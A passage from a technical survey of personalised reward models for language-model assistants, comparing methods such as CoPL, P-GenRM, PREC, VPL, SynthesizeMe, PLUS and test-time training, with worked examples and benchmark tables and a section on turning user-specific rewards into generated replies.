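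PAL has done less well in other researchers' tests on people's actual choices. Its best result in the previous section was 0.6 points above an average reward model. On the filtered Chatbot Arena comparisons, Zhang and colleagues (P-GenRM) measured 57.3% for PAL and 67.2% for the average model.

### CoPL and indirect links between users

If two users each judge eight pairs chosen at random from a set of 26,000, the chance that they share any pair is about one in 400. CoPL, a graph method by Choi and colleagues, can still connect them through other users. It links each user to every reply they have chosen or rejected. The table shows three users and six replies, with a plus sign for a chosen reply and a minus sign for a rejected one.

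| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | + | − | | | | |
| Ben | + | − | + | − | | |
| Chloe | | | + | − | + | − |

Ana and Chloe have no replies in common, but both overlap with Ben. The links for the chosen replies form a chain:

Ana — A — Ben — C — Chloe — E

CoPL starts by giving every user and every reply a random vector. In each round, it updates each vector using the vectors linked to it, treating chosen and rejected replies differently. It scales down each contribution according to how many links the user and the reply have, so that very active users don't dominate. Chloe's starting vector affects the vectors of replies C and E after one round, Ben's after two, reply A's after three and Ana's after four.

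A user's score for a reply is the product of the user's vector and the reply's vector, as in the latent factor models described earlier. Training adjusts the vectors and the update rule so that chosen replies score higher than rejected ones. Ana's vector should therefore end up close to Ben's, and Ben's close to Chloe's, so CoPL would probably predict that Ana prefers E to F.

Longer chains of agreement give weaker evidence that two users are similar. Suppose users belong to two equally large groups with opposite favourites, and each person picks their group's favourite 90% of the time. Two people who agree on one pair then have an 82% chance of being in the same group. If Ana agrees with Ben on one pair and Ben agrees with Chloe on another, the chance that Ana and Chloe are in the same group is 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%.

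The graph can only score replies it contains. To score new text, Choi and colleagues train a language model with one set of added parameters that all users share and eight alternative sets, called experts. The user's vector determines which expert the model uses.

To place a new user, CoPL finds earlier users who chose at least one of the same replies. It then averages their vectors, weighting each by how well that person's predicted choices match the new user's answers. The weights follow the Bayesian updating rule described earlier, adjusted by a temperature.

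Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 users with data derived from UltraFeedback. In one test, half of the users cared most about helpfulness and half about honesty, and each user made eight comparisons. A harder test had four groups, including one that put following instructions first and one that put truthfulness first, and each user made 16 comparisons. The table shows results with the smaller of two language models, including results for 100 new users who made as many comparisons as the known users.

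| Method | Two groups, known users | Two groups, new users | Four groups, known users | Four groups, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward model | 61.8% | 62.8% | 56.2% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 61.1% | 60.8% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| PAL | 60.0% | 59.8% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 61.6% |
| Separate model for each true group | 64.5% | 64.7% | 61.5% | 61.3% |

With two groups, CoPL's lead over the average model was small because the groups agreed on about half of the test pairs. The average model was right on 74.5% of those pairs but only 49.9% of the pairs they disagreed on. With four groups, CoPL's lead was about six points.

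Nearly all of that gain came from the graph. When Choi and colleagues fitted a vector to each known user separately, accuracy in the four-group test fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, little better than the average model. For new users, averaging the vectors of known users who had chosen one of the same replies gave 59.9%, and weighting those users by how well they matched added 1.7 points. Fitting a new user's vector by gradient descent gave only 59.2%.

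The main obstacle in these tests was the language model's difficulty in judging new text. When replies already in the graph were paired in new ways, the graph's own scores were 85% accurate with two groups and 90% with four, far above the language model's accuracy on new text. This difficulty would also explain why even separate models for the true groups did poorly. Choi and colleagues suspect that their small language models missed subtle differences between replies. They did not test models with more than 30 billion parameters.

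Every simulated user in these tests belonged to just one group, and the groups were the same size, so the results don't show how CoPL handles users with mixed tastes or small minorities. In the version they published in November 2025, Choi and colleagues added tests on Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM, and report that CoPL again outperformed other personalised reward models.

### P-GenRM and written preferences

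P-GenRM forms its groups from descriptions of what users want, which it writes before scoring any replies. Zhang and colleagues turn these descriptions into embeddings and use k-means, a standard clustering method, to find 50 centres. Each centre becomes a prototype.

At this stage, a prototype represents people with similar descriptions, but they may still choose different replies. The researchers therefore adjust each prototype using its members' comparisons. They combine the prototype with the current prompt and the most relevant of the user's past choices, then move the prototype so that the combination matches the chosen reply better than the rejected one. Penalties keep the prototype near the centre of its members and stop it from moving too far in one step. Finally, they assign each description to the prototype that is now nearest.

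P-GenRM then searches for a user's neighbours within the group whose prototype is nearest to the user's current description. It writes a new description for each prompt, so the same user can belong to one group when asking for directions and another when chatting.

Adding scores from four similar users to eight from the user's own history raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.8 on PRISM. But extra scores from the user's own history can help nearly as much.

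To test P-GenRM on new users with little history, Zhang and colleagues used LaMP-QA, a set of personal questions on subjects such as art and society. Six language models answered the questions, and three other models ranked the answers to suit each user. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with those rankings, compared with 0.619 for a much larger general-purpose model. Swapping two neighbouring places in a ranking of six changes the correlation by 0.057, so P-GenRM's lead is equivalent to one such swap across the three subject areas. The researchers did not report a LaMP-QA result for P-GenRM without similar users, and no people judged the answers.

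### PREC and a limited number of policies

In robotics, the main reason for grouping users can be the need to inspect every model. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, argue that repeating these checks for every user's own policy (the program that controls the robot's movement) would be a substantial burden and make personalisation hard to scale. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, another paper on the same method, adds that individual policies are unreliable when feedback is sparse and noisy.

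Their method, PREC, lets the company choose how many policies it can afford to validate. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to represent the robot's movements by predicting what happens next. This step uses no feedback, so users' mistakes can't affect it.
2. For each group, PREC calculates how probable the user's feedback would be under that group's reward model and assigns the user to the best match.
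3. It refits each group's reward model to the feedback of the group's current members. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a stopping point.
4. It trains one policy for each group's reward model.

Users label single movements as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. Suppose a user has labelled four movements. The first group's reward model gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, and the second group's gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.30 for the first group and 0.08 for the second, so the user joins the first. The same procedure would work for an assistant if the probabilities came from the Bradley–Terry formula.

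Training on a small group's feedback could lead to overfitting, so PREC also gives users outside the group a small weight in step 3. For a group of six out of 30 users, a weight of 0.05 would give the 24 outsiders the combined influence of 1.2 members.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 scripted users. The users differed in how much they cared about three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency. The table shows how well different methods grouped the users from 50 labels each. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much closer users' true preferences are to those of their own group than to those of the nearest other group.

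| Method | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Fit a model to each user, then group the models | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| The same, but with the three true qualities supplied | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Methods that fit each user separately before grouping users make their largest errors in that first step. PREC instead pools feedback as soon as it has provisional groups, and its advantage grows with the number of groups.

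With three or five groups and no label errors, PREC's policies satisfied users better on average than a single policy, separate policies for each user, or an adapted version of VPL. This was true for all four robots, and mostly held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. They measured satisfaction only for the 30 users whose feedback had trained the system, not for new users. They leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

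### Choosing the number of groups

More groups allow a closer fit but leave less feedback for each. If 1,000 users make ten comparisons each, five equal groups have 2,000 comparisons apiece and 50 groups have 200. In practice, groups are rarely equal. P-GenRM's 50 groups in PRISM had between 18 and 930 examples, with a median of 105. When there are more groups, they also tend to be more similar, so a new user must answer more questions before the system can choose between them.

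Chen and colleagues choose the number of prototypes by fitting PAL with different numbers and checking accuracy on held-out comparisons. In a simulation with several true prototypes, using more than one raised accuracy by 7 points. If one prototype does as well as several, as on Pick-a-Pic, the data may contain no differences that grouping can use. Developers who expect many new users should measure this accuracy on new users, since additional groups may help known users while making newcomers harder to assign to a group.

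For P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues first checked how many dimensions captured most of the variation in the written descriptions, then tried several numbers of prototypes. Accuracy rose up to 50 prototypes and then levelled off, with a slight fall at 100. P-GenRM uses its prototypes mainly to find neighbours, so it can use finer divisions than a system that trains a separate reward model for each group. The result therefore doesn't mean that PRISM contains 50 distinct kinds of user.

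The work of inspecting each policy limits how many PREC can use. Kim and colleagues compared two, three and five groups, and a company could make a similar comparison to see how much satisfaction it would lose by validating fewer policies.

### Users between groups or outside them

The PAL example had prototypes at 50 and 250 words. For someone who wants about 110 words, PAL can mix the two and favour a 110-word reply. PREC would put that person in whichever group better predicted their feedback, and they would get the same policy as someone who wants 50 words. CoPL averages the vectors of similar users, but the language model then picks a single expert, so two users with slightly different vectors can get different experts. P-GenRM also picks a single group, but half of the final score comes from the user's own history.

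Mixtures are harder to inspect than separate groups. If every prototype in PAL's linear version scores a safe reply above a dangerous one, every mixture does too, because the weights can't be negative. But a mixture can give its highest score to a reply that no prototype scores highest. In the example, the two prototypes give their highest scores to replies of 50 and 250 words, so testers who read only those would never see the mixture's 110-word reply.

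Someone who wants 400 words is outside the range between the two prototypes. PAL gets closest by giving the long prototype all the weight, which sets the ideal at 250 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't represent new users outside the region its prototypes enclose, and suggest that future versions could keep learning new prototypes.

As with individual neighbours, Bayesian updating can give one group nearly all the weight even when that group matches the user poorly. Developers can detect such cases by comparing the best group's predictions with those of the average reward model, and use the average model until a group predicts better.

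### Behaviour and demographic labels

All four methods group people by what they choose or want rather than by demographic labels such as age or religion. These labels are available before a user has answered anything, but people who share one often disagree. In the study by Ali and colleagues described earlier, agreement about toxicity was only modest among conservatives, among liberals, among women and among men.

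Suppose 60% of older users want formal replies, the rest want casual ones, and everyone picks their preferred style 90% of the time. A system that predicts an older user's choices from age alone can be right 58% of the time. If it uses one of the user's earlier choices instead, it can be right 82% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used PRISM to compare how well demographic details and past choices help a language model predict a user's choices. The model, which had not been trained for the task, predicted 52.0% of choices correctly without any information about the user. Demographic details raised this to 53.0%, and the user's past choices raised it to 56.2%. In a smaller test with OpenAI's o3, demographic details raised accuracy from 62.4% to 63.3%, while the user's own statement of how an AI should reply raised it to 64.2%.

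Grouping users by behaviour can still partly sort them by demographics. If most people who choose replies that mention prayer are religious, a group based on those choices will be mostly religious, even though nobody recorded its members' religion. Such a group may still serve its members well, but membership may reveal sensitive information about them.

Developers can also learn several reward models without identifying anyone. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use the disagreements between raters to learn them from comparisons that carry no rater identifiers or group labels. This protects the raters' privacy, but to personalise replies, developers would still need a few answers from each new user to decide which reward model fits.

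## Building a personal model instead

Neighbours, components and prototypes all describe a new user in terms of earlier users' preferences. Someone whose taste no earlier user shared may need a personal model instead. The table compares the main ways to build one.

| What belongs to the user | Size | Work to add a new user | Can the user read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward model | often billions of numbers | train it | no |
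| Low-rank parameters | tens of thousands of numbers per adapted matrix | train them | no |
| Vector | a few hundred numbers | run a trained network once | no |
| Written profile | a paragraph | have a language model write it | yes |
| Past choices in the prompt | the full text of every comparison | none | yes, by deleting or relabelling choices |

### Separate parameters for each user

A bank of separate reward models needs a lot of feedback from each person. It also takes a lot of computing time to use if developers train a separate policy against each one. *To Go Far, Go Together* tests this on simulated robots with scripted users. Ordinary training took 2.6 hours for 12 users and 22 hours for 100.

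An accurate reward model can also be a poor guide for training. Suppose two reward models rank three replies in the same order, one with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the other with rewards of 0, 0.01 and 2. Their held-out accuracy is the same, but if the language model almost never writes the third reply, training on the second reward model will barely change it. The paper's remedy is to train on the easiest reward models first, save each resulting policy, and use the saved policies as starting points for users whose reward models are harder to train on. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative, and training for 12 users took 1.1 hours. The remedy works only if the population includes users whose tastes lie between the starting policy and the harder cases.

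Low-rank adaptation, a standard way to fine-tune large models cheaply, greatly reduces the number of parameters each user needs. The parameters of a layer form a matrix, Θ. Developers freeze it and add the product of two much thinner matrices:

Θ_u = Θ + B · W_u

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one matrix B for everyone and a separate matrix W_u for each user. If Θ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and B has eight columns, Θ contains 16.8 million numbers and W_u only 32,768. At two bytes per number, adapting 64 matrices the size of Θ would take about 4 megabytes of storage per user, or 4 terabytes for a million users.

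The columns of B are the eight directions in which the layer's output can change, and W_u sets how far it moves in each direction for a given text. This resembles a component model, except that the user's weights can vary with the text. It has a similar weakness, because a new user's taste may require a direction that B lacks. Liu and colleagues prove that sharing B reduces the number of comparisons needed, but their guarantee leaves an error that depends on how diverse users' preferences are.

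On Reddit TL;DR, their method reached 74.65% accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter language model, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With an older 6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. Changing the language model therefore raised accuracy more than five times as much as changing the method. Reddit TL;DR's labellers typically made thousands of comparisons each, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for someone who has made twenty.

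### A vector for each user

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no extra training for a new user. An encoder network takes the user's past comparisons and produces a bell curve over possible vectors. The reward model then scores each reply using the prompt, the reply and a vector drawn from that curve. Developers train both networks together on everyone's comparisons, so the encoder learns which patterns of choices help predict other choices.

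A vector takes little storage and is quick to update, but people can't read it. It may also represent which training users someone resembles without representing what that person wants. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of VPL with 512 numbers per user on a simple dataset in which half of the users preferred text about dogs and half preferred text about cats. VPL predicted every choice correctly, but for new users choosing between birds and rabbits its accuracy was 45%, no better than guessing. On comparisons from real people, VPL has usually done about as well as an average reward model or slightly worse, as the earlier tables show.

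### Writing a profile from comparisons

A written profile is easier to inspect, and developers can move it from one language model to another. However, it is hard to find out why the user chose a reply. Someone who picked a short, friendly answer may have liked its length, its tone or its content, and developers can't tell which from one comparison.

SynthesizeMe, from Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, writes several possible explanations and tests them on the user's other choices:

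1. A language model looks at two replies, suggests which one the user would prefer and why, and makes a prediction. The system discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It does this for ten random selections of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts a few comparisons it has set aside.
2. The language model turns those explanations into a profile.
3. The system uses the profile to choose a few informative past comparisons, again keeping the best of ten attempts.

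To predict a new choice, a language model reads the profile, the selected comparisons and the two new replies.

The check on the explanations is weak for users with little data. If a system tests ten sets of explanations on three comparisons, and every set does no better than chance, there is a 74% chance that at least one set predicts all three correctly (assuming that the sets succeed or fail independently). Many users in the test had few comparisons. Ryan and colleagues built the benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of 7 comparisons each, and 723 PRISM participants, with a median of 22. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs of replies on which five language models strongly disagreed.

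The table shows accuracy with language models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models in the last two rows score replies directly instead of reasoning about them in words.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Running list of notes about the user | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
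| Selected past choices | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Profile | 59.2% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Profile and selected past choices | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned average reward model | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| The same, trained and used with profiles | 67.3% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

The profile helped the smaller model. With the larger one, the profile alone did no better than having no information, and adding a profile to the selected past choices did not improve results. SynthesizeMe's 3.4-point gain on PRISM over the unpersonalised 70B model therefore came from a version without a profile.

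The average reward model beat every method that relied on the prompt, but it had the advantage of being trained on tens of thousands of comparisons from the same two datasets. The benchmark may also exaggerate the gap, because choosing pairs on which language models disagree pushes the accuracy of similar models towards 50%. Still, adding profiles to the average reward model changed its accuracy by about one point or less, well within the margins of error (about 5 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.7 for PRISM).

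Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the profiles described the right people. For PRISM, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each profile strongly matched the participant's own statement of what they wanted from an AI. It found a match for 56% of the profiles written by the 70B model, compared with about 46% when the researchers paired profiles with random participants. The profiles evidently contain some personal information, but much of their content would fit almost anyone. Among the Chatbot Arena profiles, the largest clusters were about analytical depth, structured information, curiosity and accuracy, which few users would reject.

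### Training the summariser

A language model that is only instructed to summarise a user may record details that don't help predict the user's choices. In the test with cats and dogs, one such summary described the user as liking short, factual information but didn't mention cats. Nam and colleagues' method, PLUS, trains the summariser to write summaries that are useful to the reward model.

The summariser writes a summary of the user's past conversations, and the reward model uses it to predict which reply the user will choose. The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reply the user chose. A summary that leads to a probability of 0.8 gets a reward of −0.22, while one that leads to 0.5 gets −0.69. Training alternates between the two models, so the summariser learns to write summaries that the reward model can use, and the reward model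 adapts to the latest summaries.

On simulated UltraFeedback users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, PLUS reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for an average reward model and 59.9% with an untrained summariser. A reward model given the user's preferred quality reached 69.1%, so the summaries seem to have captured nearly everything that mattered. Summaries by GPT-4o gave only 59.3%, even with a larger reward model. With birds and rabbits, PLUS reached 94%, much better than VPL.

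The gain was smaller for real people. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 PRISM participants and tested on held-out conversations. PLUS correctly predicted 62.9% of choices by participants it had trained on, compared with 59.8% for the average reward model and 60.1% with past choices in the prompt. All the personalised methods did poorly for new participants.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o PLUS summaries of new participants. A reward model trained on participants' survey answers scored the resulting replies higher than GPT-4o's usual ones 72% of the time, but the participants themselves didn't judge the replies. The comparison also didn't include replies based on someone else's summary, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tailoring replies to the individual.

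### Evidence against relying on the prompt

Including a user's past choices in the prompt can improve a model even if the model hasn't learned what the user likes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on past comparisons without changing the text. They kept only cases where the swap implied that the user would now prefer the other new reply. Reward models they had trained to use such prompts changed their predictions in only 14% of these cases. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels raised this figure slightly on one dataset and lowered it on another.

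The models made some use of the past comparisons. On the two-group UltraFeedback data, including them raised one model's accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new examples was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in a user's history.

Their alternative, a form of test-time training, makes each comparison change the reward model directly. The model computes a vector k for each reply, and a matrix inside the model acts on that vector. For each past comparison, the system adds a term to the matrix that raises the scores of replies resembling the chosen one and lowers the scores of replies resembling the rejected one. With one adapted layer, the reward of a new reply with vector k changes by

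c · [Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻)] · k

Here k_i⁺ and k_i⁻ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected replies in past comparison i, and c is a constant that depends on the step size and the model's final layer. The part in square brackets closely resembles the chosen-minus-rejected vector that neighbour methods use to find similar users, but here it changes the scores without matching users.

Suppose the vectors measure brevity and formality, the user's past comparisons have differences of (2, −1) and (1, 0), and c is 0.1. The differences add up to (3, −1). A short reply with the vector (2, 0) gains 0.6, and a formal one with the vector (0, 2) loses 0.2. If the formal reply was ahead by 0.5 before these changes, the short one is now ahead by 0.3. Swapping the preference labels in both comparisons would reverse these changes and put the formal reply ahead by 1.3.

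In the researchers' label test, this method changed its predictions in 78% of cases. It was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting past choices in the prompt, because the model didn't have to read them when scoring a reply. The table shows accuracy with the smaller of two language models and four comparisons from each simulated user.

| Method | UltraFeedback, two groups | UltraFeedback, four groups | PersonalLLM |
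|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

PLUS did far worse here than in its developers' test on two groups. The studies prepared the data differently (the average reward model scored 58.1% in one and 49.9% in the other), so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to PLUS. All the users were simulated, and the language models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Larger models may make better use of a prompt. In Ryan and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test, selected past choices added about 5 points for the 70B model and nothing for a 3B one. Still, developers whose systems rely on past choices should run the label test, which they could do in an afternoon,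 before assuming that the systems have learned anyone's tastes.

Another way to improve a prompt is to learn from many users how best to write a profile. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise a handwritten instruction for writing profiles. They used data from 40 users to revise the instruction, from 30 to choose the best version and from 200 others to test it. The tasks were to predict how a user would categorise a news article and how many stars they would give a product.

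| Information in the prompt | News categories predicted correctly | Average error in star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Profile of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Profile, original instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Profile, revised instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Profile, instruction revised using mismatched users | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 relevant past items | 79.0% | 0.250 |

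The revised instruction was no better than the original, and not significantly better than one revised using the wrong people's profiles. The researchers conclude that the score guiding the revisions can't distinguish the right user's profile from someone else's. That goes further than their evidence. With 30 users, the right profiles beat the wrong ones by 3 points, with a confidence interval from −5 to +12. In the main test, a profile produced by a standard method beat a random user's profile by 8 points, which is within that interval. The score may have been too noisy to guide the revisions.

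Past items clearly beat profiles only on star ratings. A short profile may not record exactly how generous a user is with stars, while twenty past ratings show it. Generosity doesn't affect comparisons between replies, so this advantage may not carry over to them. The results show that a profile of the right person helps, but trying to improve the instruction did not.

### From memory notes to a model of one person

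The running list of notes in Ryan and colleagues' test imitated ChatGPT's memory feature. After each conversation, a language model added one to five observations about the user. With the 70B model, these notes made almost no difference to accuracy. They may still be useful for other purposes, since remembering that someone is vegetarian improves a recipe even if it doesn't help predict which style of reply they like.

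In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) dismisses most such features as collections of simple facts, like the user's city. He argues that companies go no further because separate models are expensive to train and run and don't fit standard cloud systems. He proposes a language model that learns to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences, and has founded a startup to build it.

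Developers would start with a model that can write in many voices and fine-tune it on the person's emails, chat logs and other writing. They would keep training it on new text, mixed with a small amount of older data so that it didn't forget other skills. Several copies of the model would make separate predictions. When they disagreed, the system would ask the person a question and train on the answer, so it would need to ask less often over time.

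Branwen estimates that continuous training would at least triple the cost of running a model, and that three copies would multiply it by more than six. He suggests aiming for a system that costs over $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. Because the model would contain so much private information, he expects it to need tamper-proof servers and encrypted connections.

Branwen's planned prototype would learn from about a gigabyte of his own writing, including over a million chat messages. Few people have that much text. He argues that well-chosen questions can replace most of it, because differences in personality and moral values may amount to only kilobits of information. Even one kilobit would take at least a thousand yes-or-no answers to collect. If people differ in so few ways, a modest number of shared components should also capture most of those differences without a separate model for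 each person.

A person's writing is also an imperfect guide to what they want from an assistant. Someone who sends terse emails may like detailed explanations. Branwen wants the model to produce what the person would have produced, only better, but training it to predict their text doesn't teach it which habits to improve. He also speculates that a model with a fixed identity would resist malicious instructions, because the person it imitates would have no reason to follow them, but a faithful copy might fall for the same scams as that person.

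Branwen says that only the person being emulated can judge the result, which makes it hard to tell a faithful model from a flattering one. A better test than asking whether the person likes the model's answers would be to have it predict choices they have already made but that it has never seen. He also acknowledges that language models often use facts from fine-tuning less reliably than the same facts in a prompt, and proposes training on paraphrases and questions about the text to compensate.

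### Choosing between a personal model and similarity weighting

For a user with fewer than about twenty comparisons, developers should normally use similarity weighting or a few weights on shared components, with the average reward model as a fallback. At the 25-to-1 ratio from PReF's simulation, a separate reward model would need about 250 comparisons to match weights on shared components fitted to ten. It is therefore reasonable to try low-rank parameters for one user after a few hundred comparisons, though the exact number will depend on how consistently the person chooses.

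Unusual users justify a personal model sooner. A user is probably unusual if they answer repeated questions consistently, but similarity weighting predicts their choices no better than the average reward model does. If their answers change, they may be choosing carelessly, and a personal model would learn the noise. For an unusual user with only a few dozen comparisons, test-time training is worth trying because it learns directly from that user's choices. So far, only tests on simulated users have shown its advantage, so developers should keep it only if it beats the average reward model on comparisons they have set aside.

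If users must be able to read and correct the model, developers need a written profile, even if that makes the model somewhat less accurate. The profile has to affect the scores directly, since a description of a hidden vector would let users see an error but not fix it. Developers can check this by reversing a statement in the profile, such as "prefers short answers", and counting how often the predicted choices change. If the choices rarely change, users' corrections won't have much effect.

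## Using a user's reward model to produce replies

Methods based on neighbours, components, groups or personal models all score existing replies, but an assistant also has to write them. Developers can generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score, steer the language model word by word, merge specialised models in proportions that suit the user, or train a policy (a language model that writes replies) to get high scores from that user's reward model.

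### How far to follow the reward

One formula describes the usual goal. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original language model writes reply y to prompt x. The personalised model should write it with probability

π_u(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r_u(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that each probability is the right-hand side divided by its total over all possible replies. The positive number β controls how closely the model follows the rewards.

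Suppose there are only three possible replies, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the three probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their total, 2.79, gives final probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A smaller β moves more of the probability to the reply with the highest reward.

| | First reply (reward 0) | Second reply (reward 1) | Third reply (reward 2) |
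|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| β = 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

These probabilities maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. With β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and subtracting the divergence of 0.32 leaves 1.03. Always writing the third reply would give a reward of 2, but subtracting the divergence of 1.61 would leave 0.39.

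The penalty matters because the rewards are only estimates. Suppose the user actually likes the third reply no more than the first, so its true reward is 0. With β = 1, it should have a probability of 0.13, but the faulty reward gives it 0.53. With β = 0.5, it should have a probability of 0.07 but gets 0.80. A small β therefore makes sense only when developers trust the reward model.

A language model can write too many replies for anyone to compute the total in this formula, so developers have to approximate it.

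### Choosing the best of N replies

The simplest approximation is to sample N replies from the original model, score them and show the user the highest-scoring one. Peng and colleagues' interface test worked this way, with 16 candidate screens. In the example above, four samples include the third reply with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59, so best of four favours it slightly more than β = 1 does. This method uses only the order of the rewards, so it doesn't matter if one user's rewards are on a larger scale than another's.

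*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measured how much this kind of selection could achieve. The researchers used nine datasets for which the user's own text was available, such as headlines, paper titles and tweets. For each prompt, a 7-billion-parameter language model that had seen some of the user's history wrote up to 64 candidates. The researchers scored each candidate by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares with the user's text in the same order. When they picked the highest-scoring candidate, results kept improving as the number of candidates grew to 64. Existing general-purpose reward models, which had the same history but couldn't see the user's text, achieved at most 23% of that improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

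No reward model could have achieved all of the improvement, because which of the 64 headlines shares the most words with the real one depends partly on luck.

To do better, Ma and colleagues built factorized ranking models, which reuse vectors the language model has already computed for the prompt, the user's history and each candidate, instead of processing the text again. A small network with 1 to 30 million parameters takes those three vectors and predicts the candidate's ROUGE-L. It trains on pools of 64 candidates per prompt, so its training resembles the choice it will make later.

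The 30-million-parameter network beat all four general-purpose reward models on every dataset, although each was more than 200 times its size. Fine-tuning the best of those models on the same pools gave better results, but the small network recovered 45% to 94% of that model's gain, depending on the dataset, and scored candidates in about a ten-thousandth of the time. The network also chose better candidates by BLEU, another measure of word overlap, which it had not trained on. BLEU and ROUGE-L agreed on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of pools, so the network had learned more than the quirks of ROUGE-L.

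The network may not have learned much about individuals, however. A network that had learned only what headlines usually look like would also pick candidates closer to the real one. The method also needs examples of what users would have written themselves, and people who ask an assistant for help rarely provide them.

### Steering the reply word by word

Guided generation writes one reply, rather than the N complete replies that best of N requires. At each step, it takes the most probable next words and scores each by adding a multiple of the reward for the text so far, including that word, to the word's log-probability. It then picks the word with the highest score.

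Suppose a user likes informal emails and the language model is choosing between "Dear", with a probability of 0.6, and "Hi", with 0.3. Their log-probabilities are −0.51 and −1.20. If the user's reward model scores "Dear" at 0.2 and "Hi" at 1.1, adding these scores to the log-probabilities gives −0.31 and −0.10, so the email starts with "Hi". If developers halve the weight on the reward, the totals are −0.41 and −0.65, and the email starts with "Dear".

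The reward model has to score unfinished text, which is difficult because it usually learned from complete replies and the value of an opening depends on how the reply will continue. An error in one word can also change everything that follows.

Ma and colleagues limit this risk by steering only when the language model is uncertain about the next word. On short texts and long answers, their guided replies were on average about as good as the best of two to four samples. On explanations of product recommendations they were no better than the best of two, and on news headlines they were worse than a single unguided sample. Guidance avoids most of the computation that best of N requires, but it also loses most of the improvement in reply quality.

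### Merging specialised models

Developers can also do most of the work before any user arrives. They fine-tune several copies of one language model, each to score well on a single quality, such as brevity or vividness. For each user they then average the copies' parameters:

θ_u = Σ_k λ_k · θ_k

Here θ_k stands for the parameters of the k-th specialised model, and the coefficients λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. The user gets one merged model, which uses the usual amount of compute to write a reply.

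Few users could say what merging coefficients they want. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) uses a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging to estimate them from comparisons. The method applies the Bayesian updating described earlier to all possible sets of coefficients instead of to earlier users, starting from a probability distribution centred on equal coefficients. The average of the resulting distribution is used as the estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is.

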